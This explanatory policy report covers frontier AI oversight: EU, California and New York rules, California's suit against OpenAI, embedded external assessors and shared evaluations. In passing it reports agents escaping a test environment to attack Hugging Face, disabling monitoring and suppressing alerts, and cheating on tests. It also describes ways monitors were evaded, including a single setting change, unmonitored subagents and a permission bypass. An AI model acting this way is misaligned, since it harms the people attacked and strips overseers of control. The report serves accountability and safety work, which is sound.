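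Under the Code, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also include the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more examples. Random selection prevents a developer from showing only flattering examples, but five may miss a problem. If a model cheated in 20% of its runs, five random runs would have a 33% chance (0.8^5) of including no cheating.

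The Code also requires **acceptance criteria**, the rules a developer uses to decide whether a risk is low enough. For most risks, these must include measurable tiers, usually based on capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If Kestrel's developer set its limit at 25 break-ins in 100 with a margin of five, a model that completed 22 would exceed the effective limit of 20.

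Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable under these criteria. This is a condition for release, but the developer writes the criteria and applies them first. Although the Commission does not approve models in advance, it can restrict a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation in California.

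| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Framework; report with each new model | Framework; report with each new model | Shortened framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For authorities only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; registration | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports |
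| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with a shorter limit for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does a failed test block release? | Only if the developer's framework says so | Only if the developer's framework says so | Yes for signatories, if the result makes the risk unacceptable under their own criteria |

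The American laws make more information public than the Code does, but the Code gives more to the regulator. A researcher in California can read a large developer's whole framework, apart from redactions, but has no right to random samples from its tests. Under the Code, the AI Office can see those samples, while the European public may get only a summary.

### The stricter bills that came first

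Both states considered stronger rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then convened the expert group whose report led to SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch".

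The first version of RAISE, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, likewise prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace most of it with California's approach.

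Neither bill would have made a failed test block a release automatically. The bills set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable risk", so the developer would have had to judge it first, and a court might have disagreed after the harm had occurred. Companies fairly complained that they couldn't know in advance which risks would count as unreasonable. But a developer can easily tell whether it has met a duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. New York lost a useful and fairly cheap requirement when it dropped that duty along with the prohibition.

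### Why SB 53 is difficult to carry out

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and it has since inspired laws in New York and Illinois. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, examines how to put such laws into practice. The idea is to trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates, and to California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer it.

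One early choice the report identifies is which companies to cover. With a revenue threshold of $500 million, a developer that earns $600 million must publish a risk assessment, while one that earns $400 million need not, even if their models are identical. Small firms avoid the cost of compliance, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may need another law.

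The state must also decide how detailed frameworks should be. Because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to write one that is hard to break. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) covers an early example, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this. They disagreed over whether the framework required those safeguards for every model with High cyber capability, or only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Clearer wording would have settled the matter but left OpenAI less room to defend itself. Unless California sets a minimum level of detail, a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

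The state has to sort incidents by urgency, and SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report a critical incident, provided nobody was hurt and it had not deceived the developer in this way. A broader definition would cover more near misses, which are often the best warning of a later accident, but the office would need people who could tell a serious incident from a misconfigured test.

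Ziosi and the other contributors want California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Quarterly summaries of internal risk would be slow in that situation. If research ran at five times its former speed, three months would contain fifteen months of progress at the old rate.

Some pressure for a stronger law now comes from the industry. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face.

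### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about this. OpenAI had assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

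Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that agents compromised its infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

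The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, and the state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers a large number of people. SB 53's main provisions are separate and start at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). However, the state can use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes.

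California is asking a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted one violation by both entities for each of 100,000 misled customers, the total would be $500 million. The method of counting and any order to change its testing could therefore matter much more to OpenAI than the $2,500 figure.

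OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's office alleges that, in response to its subpoenas, it received public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is accurate, even an authority with the power to demand records could not find out how many incidents there were and what had happened in each. Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. OpenAI and other companies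 often revealed incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

The suit could make developers less willing to keep such promises. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed less. Mandatory reporting weakens this incentive because withholding information is also a violation. But the fine for withholding it has to exceed what a company expects to lose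 by disclosing it, and a $1 million fine may be too small.

### The argument for publishing evidence

A developer could obey all these laws and still publish little except its own conclusions, because a summary of an assessment can be very short. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, and that AI companies should publish far more evidence themselves. Outsiders could then judge for themselves what the data meant, though they would still have to trust that nobody was lying about it.

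She doubts that companies' claims are precise enough to check yet, so she wants investigators to spend more time forming hypotheses and looking for evidence that could disprove them. Publication would then help in three ways.

AI companies could learn from what their rivals publish. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, and their researchers already read one another's system cards for practical ideas about training and monitoring. Cotra says these documents rarely give enough detail for another company to copy a method and test whether it works on its own models.

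Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster development, so they would probably balance speed and safety differently. They now know too little about what happens inside the companies to argue effectively.

The third benefit is that people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator visits a company and reports only that its practices are adequate, nobody can tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient. Given the results of Kestrel's red-teaming, one honest evaluator could cite the 1.5% of pairings and call the safeguards strong, while another could cite the 25% of testers and call them weak. Readers who saw only the verdicts would assume that the two had examined different evidence.

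Cotra doesn't claim that full transparency is possible. METR's report on Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its code or prompts, and she expects companies to keep redacting their intellectual property. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret METR's report about as well as she could. She has a professional interest in this kind of investigation, though her proposal would also expose her own work to more criticism.

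### Reasons to withhold

The most serious objection is that some evidence is dangerous to publish. If Kestrel gave usable answers about pathogens nine times, publishing those answers would do the harm that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. The developer can safely publish the rate, but then readers have to trust whoever decided that an answer was "usable", and Cotra wants readers to be able to check that kind of judgment.

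Publishing how well independent graders agreed would help, if the developer chose the right figure. Suppose two graders each mark ten of the 600 results as usable, but only four of those are the same. They agree on 588 results, or 98%, yet they disagree on 12 of the 16 that at least one of them marked as usable. The developer should therefore report how many results each grader marked and how many both did.

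Developers have a good security reason to hide how a safeguard works, but usually a weaker one to hide how well it works. An attacker who knew the exact rules that trigger an alert could write requests to avoid them. A later model might also learn about its monitors if developers described them in text that ended up in its training data. Knowing that the overall detection rate is 90% would help an attacker much less. Coverage is harder to disclose safely, because a list of unmonitored systems would show an attacker which ones to target. A developer can publish the percentage of systems it monitors and give the list to a regulator.

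Companies also invoke trade secrets. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law that requires companies to disclose their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Training data has obvious commercial value. The number of times a model evaded its monitor has much less, and a company that withholds it is more likely protecting its reputation. Sharing safety methods does conflict with protecting trade secrets, because rivals need the details to copy a technique, and those details may reveal how the company trains its models. Regulators will have to settle some of these cases one by one.

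Finally, publishing a test makes contamination more likely, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A partial release avoids most of this problem. Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions, publishes a random 100 and keeps the rest private. Outsiders can judge from the sample whether the questions are sensible. If a later model gets 90% of the public questions right and 60% of the private ones, the evaluator has strong evidence that the model was trained on the public ones. A partial release doesn't work for questions that are hazardous in themselves.

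The following division would satisfy much of Cotra's argument while respecting the better reasons for secrecy.

| Item | Public | Regulators or trusted assessors only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule and test design | All of it, with the rule fixed before testing | Nothing further |
| Results | Scores, number of runs, elicitation, intervals and cheating | Raw data for a recount |
| Biological test questions | Topics, difficulty and a few harmless examples | The full questions and answers |
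| Records of agent tests | A random sample, with working exploits redacted | Complete records |
| Successful attacks on safeguards | How many, how long they took and whether the developer fixed the weakness | The wording and method |
| Monitoring | Coverage, error rates and delays | Alert rules and the list of unmonitored systems |
| Security of model weights | The standard the company claims to meet | System layout and known weaknesses |
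| Training | Whether test material or monitor alerts influenced it | Details needed to confirm the answer |
| Incidents | What happened, when, and who discovered it | Unfixed flaws and victims' confidential data |

SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Requiring a description is sensible because readers can at least see that, for example, a biology question was removed, and ask whether a success rate was removed too.

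A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of material it keeps hidden. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file will almost certainly change the string. If Kestrel's developer published the hash of its test questions and decision rule before testing, a regulator could later confirm that the files had not changed. The hash would not show whether the questions were good, so someone with access would still have to read them.

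## Having the claims checked by outsiders

Someone still has to read the material that a developer keeps from the public. Developers have usually given outsiders little more than a model to test, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators examine their internal systems. What these examinations can establish depends on the evaluators' question and on what the company lets them see and publish.

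### Testing, auditing and investigating

Outsiders who test a model take their own measurements. With the invented model Kestrel, they might rerun the 100 simulated break-ins. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards or add evidence about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says outsiders are also worth inviting because they use independent methods and can supply missing expertise.

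Outsiders who **audit a company** compare its conduct with its promises. An auditor of Kestrel's developer would count the sessions in which the model attempted something forbidden. If there were more than five in 1,000, she would check whether staff had lost access to the model, as the developer had promised. She would not have to decide whether five was a sensible limit, so a company with a lax policy could pass.

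Outsiders who **investigate** start from an open question about risk, such as why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies this approach to whole companies. Participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. An investigation can uncover a danger that no policy mentions. But two competent teams may look in different places, so an investigation that finds nothing is harder to interpret.

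### How much access a check needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
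|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it requests, read its reasoning, switch off filters and use versions without refusal training | Outline of the training data, tools and internal test results; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Train it further, change how it selects its words and see the probabilities behind them | Settings used in deployment and the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days |
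| AL3 | See and alter the numbers inside the model as it works | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Suppose Kestrel's developer claims that the weaker version, which completed 18 of 100 break-ins, cannot complete more than 25. With AL1, outsiders can repeat the test with their own instructions and harness. A score of 34 would be strong evidence against the claim, but another 18 would not rule out a hidden ability. With AL2, they can also train Kestrel on similar break-ins. If its score rises to 41, the ability was probably easy to bring out. If it stays near 18 after a serious effort, the claim becomes much easier to believe.

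Checking this claim therefore requires AL2. AL3 would be worth the extra trouble if the outsiders suspected that Kestrel was holding back even during the additional training, because they could look inside the model for signs of this. They could also check the developer's own transcripts for higher scores that the developer had left out.

Actual access was well short of this when the paper came out in January 2026. Outside evaluators had had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a team might manage only one of the three rounds of elicitation that Kestrel's developer carried out. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could already offer AL2 safely. They also match their levels to the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely, but acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

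Even AL3 would not be enough to check most claims about the company itself. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored, yet it was not running its monitors on the test from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An outsider could have found that gap only by seeing which jobs OpenAI was running and which of them it monitored.

### Working inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for embedding outside evaluators within AI developers. An embedded assessor has much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee, and usually works in the developer's offices.

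METR piloted the idea at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. An agent could change a single setting to make its activity appear not to come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and so probably escape monitoring. The monitors also missed "subagents", helpers that an agent starts, and simple tricks reliably fooled them. METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. More access to the model alone would probably not have revealed it.

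Before an assessment begins, the developer and evaluator have to settle seven questions.

| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any part of the developer's work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can reach, and model alignment |
| How to gather evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
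| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change |
| On what terms | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance, with a specific reason for every refusal of access |
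| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text |
| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

Continuous presence is the most demanding recommendation. The argument is that developers constantly change their models, monitors and permissions, so a finding from March may be out of date by June. Other industries have precedents for this. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so Charnock et al. suggest that the inspectors' colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the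 findings.

Developers also worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. Working on site reduces this risk, because evaluators can use company computers under supervision and nobody has to send access credentials over the internet. The contract could also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting a job at a bank they have supervised. With a strong enough restriction, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival. But such a restriction would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

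More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. Their conditions are:

- **Independence.** Evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** The company hosts more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree.
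- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board and publish findings and evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security and privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not punish unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding does not depend on avoiding them.
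- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's senior risk assessors see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and can speak candidly with relevant staff one to one.

Several of the letter's signatories work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from more demand for their services. However, the letter's strictest rules on money would apply to those organisations.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

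In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. The table shows the terms reported by thezvi, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

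| Assessor and question | May see | May speak to | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research:** do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; relevant code, data, test results and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest people | Two reports, after redactions |
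| **METR:** how did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Findings, after redactions |
| **Transluce:** are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
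| **Goodfire:** what do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not further defined | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its work | Some findings as the work continues |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable. The same limit applies to redactions, although OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

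Many safety researchers say this isn't what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

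The choice of interviewees can affect whether assessors learn of an incident. Suppose 200 employees work on a system and five of them know about an unreported incident. If the company picked 20 of the 200 at random for interviews, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five was included. A company that wanted to hide the incident could make sure to pick none of them. Assessors might still find out about the incident if they could read internal messages, or if employees could speak to them without the company knowing.

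OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking key safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise, because no ordinary researcher at OpenAI works under these restrictions. Still, an assessment can answer a narrow question well. METR will set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which seems a sensible place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. But a good result there would provide little evidence about other runs. OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It has also provisionally agreed to a broader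 METR assessment of its monitors, though they have not settled its scope.

### What the first assessments could publish

Another pilot shows how much can go unpublished. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

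OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They could have checked by repeating the same attacks if they still had inside access.

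In METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, but the investigators could explain how much the redactions mattered. Amodei has proposed a narrower rule for Anthropic. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential third-party information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

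Some developers may want an exit clause that lets them stop publication altogether. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause could persuade hesitant companies to take part, but they want guarantees that a developer cannot block findings. Suppose outsiders carry out ten assessments, four find serious faults, and developers suppress three of those four. Readers would see seven reports and only one that found serious faults, a rate of 14% instead of the real 40%. If developers had to announce every assessment, readers would at least know that three reports were missing.

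Developers also have legal reasons to resist a detailed report. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could face a similar order. A voluntary system therefore creates this legal risk only for companies that invite scrutiny, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

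In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has analysed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. Cato does not use the accord's name, but this is very probably the same text, since press reports on the accord describe the same provisions.

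According to Cato, each company promises to set up robust internal controls and to give an internal team the power to carry them out. An external auditor evaluates whether the company has done both. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and reads the auditor's reports.

ITPro reports that OpenAI says its assessor programme supports its commitments under the accord. But thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If Cato describes the auditor's job correctly, OpenAI still needs an auditor.

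Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with its safety framework requirements. Developers must also describe in the framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. California regulates the auditors. Under SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with the expertise to evaluate AI risks. The agency must set the criteria by January 2028. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a registry of AI auditors, who are supposed to be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

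Cato prefers to let companies choose their own auditors, who wouldn't need a government licence. Licensing rules could quickly become outdated as methods change. A private audit can also find a weak process before it causes harm. If harm does occur, the audit's records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break their promises, because they made those promises publicly.

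But Cato also finds large gaps in the commitment, which does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", what penalties apply or what happens to a company that never signed. Cato worries that these gaps give the executive wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. That is a reason to write clearer rules and to be cautious about letting a government choose every auditor.

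Letting developers choose their own auditors also gives the auditors a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from each of three developers. If a harsh report loses it one client, it loses a third of its income, and that developer can hire a more lenient auditor. A state list such as California's can keep out incompetent auditors, but this incentive remains if developers choose from the list and pay directly. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund, and for an independent body to appoint auditors for fixed terms and pay them from that fund. The auditors could still be private and use their own methods, but no developer could dismiss one over a harsh report.

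No payment scheme will help much if there are too few qualified people. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and its AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. Three people each reading one entry every ten seconds would read about 4% of those entries in six eight-hour days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

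Continuous assessment would need far more people. Putting a team the size of Apollo's on each of the three recommended areas at each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 108 evaluators. Some would need expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers, whom the developers also want to hire.

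## Agreeing on measures that hold across developers

If each company chooses its own tests, a regulator may be unable to tell whose model is the most dangerous, even when every company assesses its models carefully. A common measure would make that comparison possible and let rivals accept the same limit, so that a cautious company would not fall behind a careless one. Governments have worked on shared tests since 2024, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a single score that every developer could track.

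### Why a common test is hard to agree on

Developers worry about different routes to harm. A company that fears misuse by novices needs to know how well its model teaches beginners, but that measure reveals little about whether the model could help an expert design something new. A company that publishes its weights has to test what people could do after training the model further, while a company that hosts its model may consider that test irrelevant.

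Companies worried about the same risk can still prefer different scores. Suppose one company's model, Kestrel, has a 34% chance of breaking into each of 100 practice networks on any given try. A rival's model, Merlin, always breaks into the same 45 networks and never into the other 55.

| | Success with one try per network | Success with ten tries per network |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 34% | 98% |
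| Merlin | 45% | 45% |

A common ceiling of 40% on single tries would block Merlin and permit Kestrel, while a ceiling of 75% on ten tries would do the reverse. Merlin's developer could reasonably argue for the ten-try score because attackers can often try again, and Kestrel's could reasonably argue for the single-try score because repeated failures may alert a defender. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a developer believed its argument or was protecting its product.

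People are often reluctant to publish the most informative tests, because the questions are hazardous or developers could train on them. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that Britain's institute kept its methods and detailed results private to prevent manipulation. But secrecy also stops others from repeating a test. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that institutes in different countries use different assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected to the lack of standardisation between it and its American counterpart.

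A neutral body could keep the test questions secret and run the test for every developer. NIST, the American standards agency, launched a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the questions themselves, though they can still train on similar ones. Companies also have to accept their scores without being able to check whether the questions were fair.

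Finally, tests go out of date faster than committees usually work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. If the length of task a model can complete doubles at the same rate, a test built on one-hour tasks at the start of a two-year negotiation would need 28-hour tasks by the end.

### Shared practice so far

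The AI Security Institute set out its plans for common technical practices on 12 October 2026, three weeks after Britain's prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The Institute thinks AI progress has outpaced several existing practices, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. Its existing shared tools include a template for evaluating safeguards against misuse, based on its recommended principles, and the Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026 with much of the code behind the Institute's own tests. Other organisations can use the Playbook as a reference architecture for their own testing systems. Using the same software removes one source of disagreement between evaluators, but they still have to agree on what to test and what score is too high.

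Ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

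Some institutes have also tested models together. The British and American institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. An international exercise in 2025 tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. In 2026, the British and American institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

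Two institutes that run the same test separately might not get the same result, and research by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests two reasons. The institute found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent can use during a test changes its measured capability, and even how fast the most capable models appear to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Two institutes would therefore need the same computing limit and the same rule for scoring cheats before they could learn much from a disagreement between their results.

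They would also need to allow for chance. If a model's true success rate is 30% and two institutes each run it 100 times, their results will differ by ten points or more about one time in seven, even if they do everything identically.

The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has recently focused on incidents. On 16 October, it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling them, with shared definitions. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent.

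A shared definition could make OpenAI's report of more than 80 losses of control comparable with another company's figure. Readers would still need to know how much activity each company had examined, because 80 incidents in a thousand hours of agent work would be far worse than 80 in a million hours. The word "significant" also lets each operator decide which events to count.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works on the same problem. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* covers what to evaluate, how to do it and how to analyse the results. Companies may well adopt practices that their own industry body recommends, but they also have a reason to recommend practices they already follow.

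Institutes in different countries can confirm each other's results only if they can test the same models, and they can lose that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share models. Press reports in 2026 said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain's AI minister later said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

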